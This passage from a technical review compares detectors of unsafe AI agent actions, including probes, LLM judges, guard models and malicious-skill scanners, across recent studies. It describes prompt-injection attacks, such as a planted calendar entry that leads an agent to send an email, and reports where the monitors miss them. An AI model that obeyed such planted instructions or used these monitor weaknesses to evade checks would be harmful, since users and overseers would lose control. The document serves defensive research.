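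Trajectory Guard adds order. It is a learned model with no hand-written detection rules. A sentence encoder first turns the task and every step into vectors. A recurrent network then goes through the steps in order, updating a summary of 128 numbers after each one, and a second network tries to rebuild the original sequence from that summary. The training loss has two parts:

L = L(contrastive) + 0.5 × L(reconstruction)

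The contrastive part is small when the task's vector is closer, by a set margin, to the summary of its own trace than to those of other traces. The reconstruction part is small when the second network can rebuild the steps. A trace can therefore look abnormal either because it doesn't suit the task or because its steps don't fit together. On a validation set, the contrastive part alone reached an F1 of 0.82, the reconstruction part alone 0.75, and both together 0.92.

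On the test set, the full model scored 0.88 on Galileo and 0.94 on AgentAlign. It did better on short traces, with an F1 of 0.96 for two to five steps and 0.87 for eleven or more. Advani attributes the drop to the fixed size of the summary, which is 128 numbers however long the trace is.

These scores may partly reflect how GPT-5 made the anomalies. Inserting steps makes a trace longer, and in both examples printed in the paper, the anomalous version has two more steps than the original. A step count, perhaps relative to the length of the task description, might therefore have detected some anomalies. Advani did not test this feature, so the study does not show how much the learned representation adds to a hand-built one.

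Advani also tested the model on 3,802 attacked traces from RAS-Eval, the dataset Zavrak used, and on 184 logs of multi-agent system failures from Who&When. It flagged 86% of the RAS-Eval traces and 92% of the Who&When logs. Neither set contained normal traces, so the false positive rate can't be measured, and a program that flagged everything would have scored 100%. The model had trained only on Galileo and AgentAlign, so it may have flagged some traces just because their format was unfamiliar.

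Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026), in *Divergent Paths*, got much better results from mean pooling. They used a frozen encoder to turn each action and observation into a vector of 3,072 numbers, which makes a trace a path through the embedding space. They left out the agent's written reasoning because it added no useful signal. They aimed to predict whether the agent would succeed at its task, in customer service, function calling and simulated medical diagnosis. For each task that had both successes and failures, they ran each of three agent models 50 times.

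An SVM that used the mean of each path reached AUROCs between 0.77 and 0.93 across the nine combinations of benchmark and agent model. Gill and colleagues also trained an encoder, Precog-RM, which processes the whole path before pooling and compares a new run with the average representations of a few known successes and failures. Its AUROCs ranged from 0.78 to 0.95 and were on average only 0.01 higher than the SVM's.

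Pooling probably worked here and failed in Advani's test partly because Gill and colleagues trained a separate SVM for each task, using about 33 labelled runs, so differences between tasks did not add noise. A failing run may also differ from a successful one at many steps, which would move the mean by more than d/n. The result shows that mean pooling can keep a useful signal when the signal is spread across many steps and the classifier compares runs of the same task. Neither condition holds for an operator who wants to catch one bad email among varied requests.

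The trained encoder helped most when labels were scarce. With one known success and one known failure per task, its AUROC was 0.06 to 0.12 above the strongest alternative. It also carried over fairly well to new agent models. Encoders trained on one model's runs averaged 0.795 on the other two models, and those trained on two models' runs averaged 0.835 on the third. The figure was about 0.86 when the training data included the tested model. But on a benchmark missing from the training data, the trained encoder did no better than an untrained one.

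Predicting success also differs from predicting safety. If the user in session A asked the agent to email three files and the agent emailed them to Omar, a check that the email went out would count the session as a success. In OSGuard, the desktop tests described earlier, every "unsafe completion" achieved the user's nominal goal but broke a safety constraint, so a perfect predictor of nominal success would have approved all of them.

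### Probes on a language model's activations

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a vector for each token. These activations depend on everything the model has read so far, so the vector at the end of a prompt can contain information about the whole trace. A probe takes the vector h at one layer and one token and computes a score, often by logistic regression:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

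Training sets the weights w and the constant b, and leaves the language model unchanged. An even simpler probe averages the training vectors for safe and unsafe cases separately, then checks which average is closer to a new vector.

Probes need more access than the other methods because the operator must be able to extract activations, which providers of most leading models do not allow. The prompt used to collect activations must also match the one that led to the agent's decision. *Exposure Is Not Commitment* (Sinha, 2026) found that early results were too good because the collection prompts leaked the proposed tool call and the state of the attack. Removing that information fixed the problem.

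Sinha's main question was what a probe learns when its developer trains it to find unsafe actions. The experiment used AgentDojo, a test environment in which attackers plant instructions in the data that an agent reads. The agent, Qwen2.5-7B, had tasks such as finding the date of the user's next yoga class, while a calendar entry told it to send an email first. There were 280 cases:

- 40 clean cases, with no planted instruction;
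- 99 attacked cases in which the agent did not make the attacker's tool call;
- 141 attacked cases in which it did.

The obvious way to train a probe is to contrast the 141 unsafe cases with the 139 safe ones. Every unsafe case contains a planted instruction and 40 of the safe ones don't, so evidence of an attack helps separate the two groups even though it doesn't indicate how the agent will respond. The probe separated attacked-but-safe cases from clean ones perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.000. Before the action, it separated unsafe cases from attacked-but-safe ones with an AUROC of only 0.672. It raised an early alarm in all 141 unsafe cases, but also in all 99 attacked-but-safe cases and 18 of the 40 clean ones.

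Sinha then retrained the probes on attacked cases alone, so they could no longer rely on whether an attack was present. The table gives AUROCs for predicting the unsafe call before the agent made it. In the last column, no user task appears in both the training and the test data.

| Method | Training cases | AUROC | AUROC, tasks kept apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-average probe | All 280 | 0.672 | – |
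| Nearest-average probe | 240 attacked | 0.763 | 0.747 |
| Logistic probe | 240 attacked | 0.853 | 0.795 |
| TF-IDF on the visible text | 240 attacked | 0.855 | 0.780 |

Changing the training cases raised the score from 0.672 to 0.763. Switching to a logistic probe raised it further to 0.853, so comparing the first and third rows would overstate the benefit of better training data.

TF-IDF word counts predicted the unsafe call about as well as the activations did, and this result matters more for the choice between representations. The activations were clearly better only at detecting that an attack was present, where TF-IDF scored 0.790. Results were similar on two other agent models. With tasks kept apart, the activation probe scored 0.856 and TF-IDF 0.806 on Mistral-7B, and both scored 0.905 on OLMo-2-7B.

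The obvious training method also teaches probes different things on different models. On Mistral-7B, the probe predicted the unsafe call fairly well, at 0.835, but ranked clean cases as more dangerous than attacked-but-safe ones. Nearly all of the safe cases in its training data contained an attack. On OLMo-2-7B, the probe picked up both exposure to an attack and compliance with it. A single AUROC for "unsafe against everything else" would hide these differences, so developers should report exposure and compliance separately.

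Sinha counts a case as unsafe when the agent picks a tool that serves the attacker. If the user had asked for an email and the attacker had only changed the address, as could have happened in session A, the agent would have picked the expected tool and the case would not have been labeled unsafe. The attacks also weren't designed to fool the probe, so the scores are best treated as upper limits.

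### LLM judges and guard models

An LLM judge receives a written instruction, such as a definition of "unsafe", followed by the trace. The developer doesn't have to train it and can change the definition by editing the prompt. Because a judge needs only text, it can monitor agents whose internals the developer can't access. It also does not average the steps into one vector, so it avoids the dilution described above. A guard model does the same job but has been trained for safety decisions.

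A judge can still miss relevant information in the text. In Sinha's study, Qwen estimated from the visible text whether an attack was present and whether Qwen would comply. Its AUROC was 0.985 for detecting attacks but only 0.615 for predicting compliance. TF-IDF reached 0.855 on compliance, so the text contained a signal that Qwen did not use without training. A larger model might do better, but Sinha did not test one.

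In June 2026, Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan compared prompted models as guardrails for computer use. Each model received the screen state as a screenshot and a structured description. On the 324 actions, Gemini 3 Pro Preview had an accuracy of 79.9% and a macro-F1 of 0.80, GPT 5.1 had 63.3% and 0.62, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 60.2% and 0.60. All three models date from 2025, so current ones may score higher.

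The averages combine very different results on easy and hard cases. Gemini made no mistakes on 49 ordinary actions, all of which were allowed. On 58 actions from tasks with added hazards, no model had a macro-F1 above 0.48. The highest accuracy was 56.9%, while a program that always answered "allowed" would have scored 53.4%. These hazards depend on details of the situation, such as which browsing history the user wanted to keep. They probably resemble a competent agent's mistakes more than the openly unsafe actions elsewhere in the test do. The models' poor results on these hazards also help explain why the strongest guardrail prevented so few unsafe completions in full tasks.

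In *TraceSafe*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 13 general language models and 7 specialised guardrails on more than 1,000 tool-call traces. They started with successful traces and used code to introduce one of 12 problems, such as a planted instruction, a leaked access key or a call to a tool that does not exist. Each altered trace stops at the problem, so the test measures whether a guardrail can intervene partway through a session.

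The table shows how four of the models did when asked only whether a trace was safe. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the two shares before it, so a program that always gives the same answer gets 50%.

| Model | Unsafe traces correct | Safe traces correct | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b (general) | 53.5% | 65.2% | 59.3% |
| Llama3-8B (specialised) | 19.2% | 97.5% | 58.4% |
| GPT-5 mini (general) | 86.4% | 17.1% | 51.7% |
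| Qwen3-14B (general) | 82.4% | 14.5% | 48.4% |

Most of the general models flagged nearly everything, while the openly available specialised ones flagged very little. Chen and colleagues conclude that general models consistently outperform specialised guardrails. Most general models did catch a larger share of unsafe traces, but several specialised models had higher balanced accuracy than most general ones in this test. No model's balanced accuracy exceeded 62.8% in either version of the yes-or-no test.

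The form of the question made a large difference for some models. When Qwen3-14B had to choose between broad kinds of risk, its balanced accuracy rose from 48.4% to 83.6%, mainly because it stopped flagging most safe traces. Gemini 3 Flash improved only from 54.7% to 56.4%. A judge's score therefore applies to a model together with its prompt, and an operator who changes either one needs to measure it again.

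Skill at handling structured data seems to matter more than general safety training. Chen and colleagues found that performance on their test had a correlation of 0.79 with performance on tasks that turn structured data into text, but almost none with resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to make a model ignore its safety rules. Accuracy held up on longer traces and improved at later steps. This contrasts with Trajectory Guard's decline on long traces and with the losses expected from mean pooling.

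Fine-tuning can improve a judge considerably. In *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B to say whether a trace is anomalous and to name the first faulty step. They used low-rank adaptation, which leaves each original weight matrix W₀ fixed and adds the product BA of two small trainable matrices, so that a layer computes (W₀ + BA)x. This changed only 1.8% of the parameters. Macro-F1 rose from 70.4% to 81.8%, and the share of cases in which the model named the right step and gave a matching description rose from 5.5% to 53.8%.

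The anomalies were malfunctions, such as reasoning errors, loops and failures to stop, not attacks. Liu and colleagues made them by inserting an error into a good trace and having a language model write the rest. The fine-tuned model could therefore have learned to detect the change of writer as well as the error. A test on an unseen domain reduces the worry that it had memorised particular tasks. After training on mathematics, reasoning, programming and web tasks, it reached a macro-F1 of 83.1% on simulated physical tasks, almost the same as a model trained on all five domains (83.8%). It was worse than that model at identifying the faulty step, scoring 38.3% compared with 52.5%. Because the anomalies in the unseen domain were made the same way, this test does not rule out that the model relied on the change of writer.

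Other recent guard models focus on earlier intervention or smaller size. *ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues) used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, to train a guard that evaluates tool calls before they run. *UniGuard* (2026) presents a model with 0.6 billion parameters and tests it on agent formats missing from its training data, including those in ATBench. *ATBench* gives each trace one verdict and doesn't label individual steps, so a guard can get a trace right for the wrong reason. Liu and colleagues found a similar problem when they scored only the step number. Models appeared to find the faulty step about 71.5% of the time, but they had often guessed the number without identifying the error.

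## Comparisons on the same data

Pathak and colleagues tested path counts without an embedding baseline, and Advani tested embeddings without a step count, so neither study shows which kind of input works better. Zavrak tested both kinds on the same traces, and embeddings performed much better, though only against a small set of structural features. The other comparisons below concern agent skills, which are installable packages of instructions and scripts that give an agent a new ability. The classifiers in these comparisons assess a package before anyone installs it, so the results are only indirect evidence about agent actions.

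### Structural features against embeddings

RAS-Eval, Zavrak's main dataset, has 80 tasks involving calendars, alarms, files, databases and web search. Its benign traces come from eight language models, while its attacked traces all come from one, glm-4-flash. The attacker changed both arguments and responses in 81.9% of the attacked traces, only the responses in 11.1%, and only the arguments in 7.2%.

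Zavrak turns each trace into a graph. Every tool call is a node, and links join consecutive calls as well as calls that pass the data-flow test described earlier. The two kinds of input differ in the numbers attached to each node:

- Structural features: an indicator for each of the 34 tools, the numerical fingerprint of the arguments and the length of the response, which makes 36 numbers.
- Embeddings: 384 numbers for the arguments and 384 for the response, from a frozen sentence encoder that receives at most 512 characters of each.

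A graph neural network updates each node's numbers by combining them with those of the linked nodes. Zavrak's networks do this twice, take the mean and maximum over all nodes, and pass the result to a small classifier. GraphSAGE and the graph attention network (GAT) are two such designs, and GAT learns how much weight to give each neighbour. The other classifiers don't use the graph. Their input is the mean and maximum of the embeddings, 1,536 numbers per trace.

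The table shows AUROCs averaged over three runs. No task appears in both the training and the test data. A dash means that Zavrak gives no result.

| Classifier | Structural features | Embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| GraphSAGE | 0.640 | 0.917 |
| GAT | 0.640 | 0.891 |
| Neural network without a graph | – | 0.896 |
| Linear SVM | – | 0.891 |
| Logistic regression | – | 0.917 |
| Random forest | – | 0.974 |
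| XGBoost | – | 0.975 |

Zavrak may have used one result in two places, since both figures are 0.640. The structural score had a standard deviation of 0.106 across runs, so two separate experiments would rarely agree to three decimals. Embeddings lead in either case, by 27.7 points if the 0.640 belongs to GraphSAGE and by 25.1 if it belongs to GAT.

The graph adds little. With embeddings, GraphSAGE scored 0.021 higher than the network without a graph, and GAT scored 0.005 lower. XGBoost on pooled embeddings caught 92.7% of attacked traces with a false positive rate of 7.1%. Pooling therefore kept most of the signal here, unlike in Advani's test, where the detectors had no labelled anomalies to learn from.

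The measured advantage of embeddings depends on how the data is split. The random split described earlier raised GAT's AUROC by 25.8 points with structural features but by only 10.1 with embeddings, to 0.992. Using only random splits would have shown a gap of 9 points between the two kinds of input instead of 25, and would have made both look much closer to ready for use.

Embeddings also needed a fair number of labelled traces. In a separate test, GAT with embeddings had an AUROC of 0.584 with 1% of the labels, 0.707 with 5% and 0.800 with 10% (roughly 350 traces). Zavrak tried to reduce this need by first training the network on unlabelled benign traces, but this lowered the score on RAS-Eval at every label fraction. There is no matching test of structural features with few labels.

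### What Zavrak's comparison leaves open

The hand-built features in the experiment were weak. They included no step count, duration or measure of repetition, and no domain feature such as "recipient is outside the company". Their only readable information about content came from the data-flow links, which the embedding side also had. The result is good evidence against tool names, argument fingerprints and response lengths, but it provides little evidence about hand-built features in general.

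Zavrak also never trained a tree ensemble on the structural features, although Pathak and colleagues and Sequeira and Iqbal both used one for their hand-built features. XGBoost scored 0.975 with embeddings, 0.058 higher than GraphSAGE, but there is no XGBoost score for the structural features to compare it with. The same gain would raise the structural features' score to about 0.70, still far below the embeddings' score, but the gain might not be the same.

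The paper defines a combined mode, which joins the structural features to the embeddings, but reports no result for it. That result could have shown whether tool names and response lengths help a classifier that already has the text. Zavrak didn't test TF-IDF either, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from pretraining.

Results by type of attack point to a more serious gap. In one run, GraphSAGE with embeddings caught:

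- 86.9% of 527 traces in which the attacker changed both arguments and responses;
- 81.8% of 77 traces with changed responses only;
- 36.8% of 57 traces with changed arguments only, which is 21 traces.

Session A would belong to the last group if an attacker had replaced Lena's address with Omar's. Zavrak's explanation is that one new value barely changes the embedding, as described earlier for these two sessions. A domain feature that checks recipients or file paths tests that value directly. The experiment therefore doesn't compare embeddings with this kind of hand-built feature on the attacks where embeddings did worst.

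The agent model also differs between the two classes. Every attacked trace came from glm-4-flash, so a classifier could score well partly by recognising how that model writes arguments. Zavrak tested whether structural features could identify glm-4-flash among benign traces, and they could not (AUROC 0.41). Embeddings might still identify it, as Zavrak acknowledges, and that would inflate only the embeddings' scores. Using benign and attacked traces from the same model would avoid the problem, but RAS-Eval has too few benign traces from glm-4-flash. It is unknown how much of the 25-point gap comes from embeddings recognising the model.

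On ATBench, a random forest had the best AUROC with embeddings, but it reached only 0.784, catching 61.3% of unsafe traces and flagging 21.1% of safe ones. ATBench has no shared tasks that must be kept apart, so Zavrak split the traces at random within each label. Most traces are short, with a median of two or three calls, and Zavrak considers the attacks subtler. The "attack" label also includes the agent's own mistakes. Zavrak reports no result for structural features on ATBench, so only the RAS-Eval results support the claim that embeddings beat them.

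A third dataset pools the first two and adds 832 benign traces from another agent framework. XGBoost scored 0.986 on it. But all the traces from the added framework were benign, so a classifier could label them correctly just by recognising their format. Zavrak therefore does not treat this score as evidence that the detector works on new sources.

### Word counts and rules for screening skills

A skill usually has a main file of plain-language instructions and may include scripts. Scanners use rules to check these files for signs of danger, such as a command that downloads and runs a remote script. Each rule works much like a domain feature with a fixed threshold.

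Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Malicious SkillBench*, collected skills from 13 public sources. Removing duplicates and skills with conflicting labels left 9,740, of which 7,505 are malicious. They compared word and character counts (TF-IDF), three rule-based scanners and a deliberately simple baseline that uses five hand-built features: the numbers of characters, lines, headings, code blocks and links in the main file. They did not test any pretrained model.

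On a random split, the simple baseline had a macro-F1 of 0.486, barely above the 0.435 from labeling every skill malicious. A linear SVM on word counts reached 0.932. As in Zavrak's study, features that ignored the wording did badly, but here a method without pretraining was enough to beat them.

The SVM's score depended heavily on where the test skills came from. Its macro-F1 fell only to 0.916 when Wang and colleagues kept each family of similar malicious skills on one side of the train-test split, but it fell to 0.665 when they held out three whole sources. The table shows the results on those sources, which contain 839 malicious and 545 benign skills. The first row is calculated from these counts.

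| Detector | Malicious skills flagged | Benign skills flagged | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag every skill | 100% | 100% | 0.377 |
| Word counts with SVM | 95.6% | 62.4% | 0.665 |
| SkillFortify | 25.3% | 49.9% | 0.349 |
| Cisco's scanner | 2.5% | 1.1% | 0.308 |
| SkillSpector | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.281 |

None of these detectors would be much use to a marketplace. The SVM caught nearly all the malicious skills but also flagged most of the benign ones. Cisco's scanner and SkillSpector raised few false alarms, mainly because they flagged few skills of any kind. SkillFortify did worse than chance, flagging a larger share of benign skills than of malicious ones.

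The sources differ in class balance as well as writing style. One of the three contributed 728 malicious skills and no benign ones. Another contributed 455 benign skills and 21 malicious ones, and accounts for 293 of the SVM's 340 false positives. The training data was also about 80% malicious, which makes a classifier more likely to flag unfamiliar text. With equal numbers of each class, the false positive rate fell from 62.4% to 43.3% and macro-F1 rose to 0.710. Wang and colleagues therefore do not attribute the whole drop in performance to unseen sources.

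Some of the failure may come from the threshold. Wang and colleagues kept the SVM's default, and macro-F1 does not show whether a stricter threshold would have separated the two classes better. Even if it would have, an operator facing a new source would need labelled skills from that source to choose one.

The scanners were also at a disadvantage because Wang and colleagues gave every detector only the main instruction file, whereas the scanners can also inspect scripts. They also turned off SkillSpector's optional language model and counted only high and critical alerts from Cisco's scanner. The choice of which alerts to count matters a great deal. In another study, described below, an alert of any severity counted as a detection, and Cisco's scanner caught 91% of malicious skills but flagged 55% of benign ones. The false positive rate of about 1% applies to one configuration and shouldn't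 be taken as typical of rules.

### Uneven coverage and false alarms

Hand-built measures can do well when attacks leave visible marks. Chen, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *SkillsMetric*, combined five of them into one score:

S = 0.15s₁ + 0.20s₂ + 0.30s₃ + 0.15s₄ + 0.10s₅ + bonus

Here s₁ measures dangerous patterns in the text, s₂ unusual byte statistics, s₃ flows of data from a sensitive source to an outside destination, s₄ odd combinations of software packages, and s₅ mismatches between a skill's stated purpose and what its code does. The bonus is 5 points when two independent measures respond and 10 when at least three do. Chen and colleagues chose the weights by hand and used 25 as the cut-off.

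The score had an AUROC of 0.93 on a test set of 2,000 benign and 266 malicious skills. Most of the malicious skills were made by inserting an attack into a real skill. Detection rates varied widely by attack type. They exceeded 90% for some attacks that leave distinctive traces in code, were much lower for manipulation in plain language, and were zero for one type that uses only ordinary commands. Several types had a dozen examples or fewer, so their rates are rough estimates.

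Chen and colleagues also scored the main files of 138,133 public skills, and 1.75% reached the cut-off. Most of the highest-scoring skills they inspected were legitimate security tools, which trigger the rules because they contain the same constructs as attacks.

False alarms become a bigger problem when malicious skills are rare. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, collected 98,380 skills from two marketplaces. To select 4,287 candidates, they used hand-written patterns and a language model that checked the instructions. They ran each candidate for up to 60 seconds in an isolated sandbox with fake credentials as bait. They reviewed the 762 that did something suspicious and confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16% of the collection.

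They report that a scanner based on regular expressions (patterns for matching text) had a precision of at most 1.1%, even if it caught every malicious skill. One of its rules matched any call to a function named "compile" and so flagged a harmless Python command that prepares a text search. Their pipeline, which added the sandbox and human review, had a precision of 99.6%, which they describe as a 90-fold improvement.

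The two precision figures are not comparable, however. The 99.6% comes from a test with 150 malicious and 150 benign skills. The scanner's figure cannot come from that set, where a detector that catches every malicious skill has a precision of at least 50%. It fits the whole collection, where benign skills outnumber confirmed malicious ones by 626 to 1. With perfect recall, a precision of 1.1% there implies a false positive rate of:

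(157 / 98,223) × (0.989 / 0.011) = 0.144

On a balanced set, the same scanner would have a precision of 1 / (1 + 0.144), or about 87%. The sandbox probably still helped, but by much less than 90-fold.

The balanced test was also easy for the pipeline. The malicious skills came from the 157 that the pipeline had already confirmed, and the benign skills came from those that had matched none of the initial patterns. The test included few difficult cases, such as benign security tools that look dangerous.

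The labels are also doubtful. Liu and colleagues reviewed 413 of the 4,130 candidates they had not confirmed and judged that 93.2% contained malicious code that the sandbox had failed to trigger. If the same share applies to the rest, about 4,000 of the 4,287 candidates were malicious, and the initial selection had a precision of about 93%, compared with 3.7% when only confirmed cases are counted. A test that uses only confirmed cases as its malicious class would then count most of the real threats as false alarms by the rules.

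### What language models and runtime evidence add

*Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé, 2026) compares strict text patterns with an LLM judge on 141 skills, 21 of them malicious. Neither method raised a false alarm. The patterns caught 4 malicious skills. The judge caught 10 when it scored every passage, and 11 or 12 when a small language model first picked out the 5 or 10 most suspicious passages in each skill. The judge's lead over the patterns is fairly convincing despite the small sample, but the gain of one or two skills from selecting passages is not. Etteib and colleagues also trained a lighter encoder classifier, but their table of detection results doesn't include it.

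Hand-built features won one part of this study. The small model ranked passages by attention, which measures how strongly a model's processing draws on each part of its input. Etteib and colleagues compared this with a simple count of suspicious keywords:

| Passages kept | Keyword count finds the attack | Attention finds the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 of 21 | 4 of 21 |
| 5 | 18 of 21 | 18 of 21 |
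| 10 | 18 of 21 | 20 of 21 |

The keyword count was better at picking the single most suspicious passage. It stopped improving once it could keep five passages, because it never selects a passage without keywords.

Etteib and colleagues then scanned 134,934 skills from three marketplaces and compared detectors on 78 skills they had reviewed by hand. Their system caught 62 of the 65 malicious skills, while SkillSpector caught 13 and Cisco's scanner caught 10. But the sample was drawn from skills their own LLM-based detectors had flagged, so high recall was almost guaranteed. Their system also flagged 7 of the 13 benign skills, while SkillSpector flagged 1 and Cisco's scanner flagged none. Its F1 score was 0.925, compared with the 0.91 it would have received for labeling all 78 skills malicious.

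*The Devil Wears Markdown* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) contains the closest comparison of rules, a language model and runtime evidence. It tests several systems on 80 malicious and 60 benign skills. The first row of the table is calculated from those counts.

| System | Malicious skills flagged, of 80 | Benign skills flagged, of 60 | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag every skill | 80 | 60 | 0.73 |
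| Cisco's scanner, rules only | 73 | 33 | 0.79 |
| Cisco's scanner with an LLM | 68 | 40 | 0.72 |
| LLM agents, skill content only | 54 | 21 | 0.70 |
| LLM agents with static findings | 28 | 3 | 0.50 |
| LLM agents with runtime evidence | 63 | 5 | 0.85 |
| LLM agents with both | 68 | 5 | 0.89 |

The rules had a higher F1 than the language models that were given only the skill's content, mostly because of where each system set its threshold. The rules flagged more of both malicious and benign skills, which tends to raise F1 when most of the test set is malicious. In balanced accuracy, the rules scored 68% and the LLM agents 66%, which is practically a tie on 140 skills. Adding an LLM to Cisco's scanner made it less accurate on both classes, though the LLM was small, with 8 billion parameters.

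Giving the LLM agents a list of static findings reduced false positives from 21 to 3, but it also reduced the number of malicious skills caught from 54 to 28. The findings came from a collection of 58,674 general-purpose rules, many written for ordinary malware. One part of that collection, tested alone, produced an average of 106 alerts on benign skills and 60 on malicious ones. A long list of rule matches evidently differs from a few well-chosen domain features.

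Runtime evidence made the largest difference, raising F1 from 0.70 to 0.85, but some of that gain may have come from a stronger model. To produce the evidence, Truong-Le and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 inspect each skill, run the safe parts in a sandbox and record which actions it skipped as unsafe. The evidence therefore includes Claude's interpretation of the skill as well as what the skill did. Hand-written patterns then scored these records, giving little weight to Claude's warnings unless something in the skill supported them. A comparison with the same model only reading the skill would have shown how much running it added.

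The test skills also came from the same public sources used to develop the system, and nobody had independently checked some of the benign ones for security problems. Wang and colleagues found that performance dropped steeply on new sources, so the 0.89 may not hold for skills from elsewhere.

*SkillsMetric* also compares its hand-built score with language models. Averaged over seven types of code attack, the score detected 67.5%. Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned a threat in 69.3% of its runs, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 29.6%. Chen and colleagues call the comparison preliminary. The models were running the skills as agents and were not told to screen them, and the two received different samples. There were also no benign skills to measure false alarms. The hand-built score's lead over Gemini is therefore weak evidence for using rules as a screen.

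### The results side by side

Neither Zavrak nor any of the five skill studies tests domain features, embeddings and an LLM judge all on the same dataset. None of them shows hand-built features beating a pretrained representation on agent traces. The closest cases are the keyword count and Cisco's rules, but both concern skills, and the results depend on how many passages the system keeps or which measure is used.

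| Study and data | Features or methods | Split | Result | Main confound or limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zavrak, RAS-Eval | Structural features; embeddings | Tasks kept apart | AUROC 0.640 and 0.917 with GraphSAGE; 0.975 for embeddings with XGBoost | All attacks come from one agent model; no domain features |
| Zavrak, ATBench | Embeddings | Random within each label | Best AUROC 0.784 | No hand-built baseline |
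| Wang and colleagues, 9,740 skills | Word counts; rules | Random; three sources held out | Word counts: macro-F1 0.932, then 0.665; rules: at most 0.349 on new sources | Sources differ in their share of malicious skills; scanners received only the main file |
| Chen and colleagues, 2,266 skills | Five hand-built measures | None; weights set by hand | AUROC 0.93 | Mostly artificial attacks, few of some types |
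| Liu and colleagues, 98,380 skills | Text patterns; static and runtime checks | Whole collection; balanced set of 300 | Precision at most 1.1%; 99.6% | The two figures come from different populations |
| Etteib and colleagues, 141 skills | Text patterns; LLM judge | Separate skills | 4 of 21 caught; 10 to 12 of 21 | Very few malicious skills |
| Truong-Le and colleagues, 140 skills | Rules; LLM agents; LLM agents with static and runtime evidence | Separate skills, shared sources | F1 0.79; 0.70; 0.89 | A stronger model produced the runtime evidence |

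## Conditions under which hand-built features win

Hand-built features should do best when a checkable fact defines the harm, when labelled traces are scarce, when an exact value matters more than its meaning, and when the evidence consists of numbers. None of the comparisons so far tested them under these conditions, and much of the support for the conditions comes from other fields.

| Condition | Evidence from agent data |
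|---|---|
| A checkable fact defines the harm | The advantage follows from the definition. Tests of written rules show how much depends on foresight. |
| Few labelled traces | In one comparison, simple rules beat a trained classifier, but both used hand-built features. |
| An exact value matters | Indirect. Most measurements come from text search. |
| The evidence is numeric | One direct comparison, with mixed results. |

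### A checkable fact defines the harm

Suppose a company lets its agent pay invoices of up to €500. Code that compares the amount with 500 classifies every payment correctly, including those of €499.99 and €500.01, and needs no labelled traces. A classifier that learns the limit from examples can only approximate it. With 160 labelled payments at random amounts between €0 and €1,000, the nearest ones below and above the limit are about €12 apart on average, and the labels don't show where in that gap the limit lies. An embedding makes the task harder because it represents the amount only indirectly.

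If the company also forbids emails to outsiders, the outside-recipient feature gives the correct label for session A by definition. This is an advantage for an operator who wants to enforce the rule. In an experiment it would be a flaw, as it was with the cycle labels in the IBM study, because the result would not measure performance on harder cases.

Facts that define the harm in a given setting can be hard to find. King, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, recorded 4,047 sessions of a Claude coding agent, some with tampered tools, planted instructions or harmful user requests. Besides the agent's own records, they kept its system calls, which are the requests programs make to the operating system to open a file, start another program or use the network. They scored each session by how many default rules it triggered in Falco,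 an open-source tool that watches for suspicious system calls on Linux. The AUROC was 0.572, barely above chance. Falco's rules also check facts, but Falco's developers chose them for servers, whereas a coding agent starts programs, searches folders and contacts outside addresses in its normal work.

Rules can also block legitimate behaviour that nobody foresaw. Sequeira and Iqbal tested Progent, which enforces written policies, on two sets of traces. On traces from an older, smaller set of tasks, it allowed 93.7% of benign traces and blocked 88.4% of attacks. On their larger and more varied dataset, it blocked 97.7% of attacks but allowed only 69.2% of benign traces.

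Sequeira and Iqbal also built a version of Agent-Sentry around 11 hand-written yes-or-no checks, such as whether every sensitive value appears word for word in the user's request. Its rules are combinations of answers that occur only in benign calls or only in attacks, found by searching labelled traces. The system allowed 89.3% of benign traces when they built the rules from four-fifths of the larger dataset and tested them on the rest, and 99.8% when they built and tested the rules on the same traces. It blocked about 95% of attacks in both cases. The gap suggests how much it would help to know all legitimate behaviour in advance, though the 99.8% is not a fair estimate of accuracy on new traces.

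The main argument against relying on checkable facts is that a language model may recognise a harm that nobody listed. Human knowledge about harm can help in a prompt as well as in code. King and colleagues asked Qwen3-235B, without training or examples, to judge sessions from the agent's records and a summary of its system calls. Its AUROC rose from 0.520 with a basic instruction to 0.747 when they added descriptions of common attacks and their typical signs. For a payment limit, code is still the better choice because it makes the comparison exactly and gives the same answer every time.

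### Few labelled traces

Zavrak's pooled embeddings have 1,536 numbers per trace. Suppose a developer has 160 labelled traces and puts their embeddings in a matrix X with 160 rows and 1,536 columns. The vector y holds the labels, +1 for unsafe and −1 for safe. A linear classifier with weights w fits every label if

Xw = y

If no trace's row in X is a weighted sum of the other rows, this equation has a solution for every possible y. The classifier could then fit the training data perfectly even if the labels were random, so a perfect fit is no evidence that it has learned anything about safety.

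With 16 features, as in the IBM study, a linear classifier can fit very few labellings. A formula by the mathematician Thomas Cover gives the number of ways to label N points in d dimensions that a linear rule can fit:

2 × Σ C(N − 1, k), for k from 0 to d

Here C(N − 1, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from N − 1. For 160 traces and 16 features, the rule can fit fewer than one in 10²⁶ of the 2¹⁶⁰ possible labellings. If it separates safe from unsafe traces, chance is a very unlikely explanation.

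This argument holds only if the developer chooses the features without looking at the labels, since using the labels to pick the best 16 out of hundreds would bring the problem back. It also applies only to linear rules, because a tree ensemble can memorise 160 traces from a handful of features if no two traces have the same values.

In practice, developers rarely train a linear classifier on embeddings without regularisation, which penalises large weights. A common form, ridge regression, minimises

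‖Xw − y‖² + α‖w‖²

where α sets the strength of the penalty. The classifier then behaves as if it had fewer inputs. Its effective number of dimensions is

d_eff = Σ λᵢ / (λᵢ + α)

where λᵢ measures how much the training traces vary along direction i. With 160 traces, at most 160 directions have any variation. Suppose that 20 of them have λ = 100, the other 140 have λ = 1, and α = 10. Then d_eff = 20 × 100/110 + 140 × 1/11, or about 31. A classifier with 31 effective dimensions has much less room to fit noise than one with 160.

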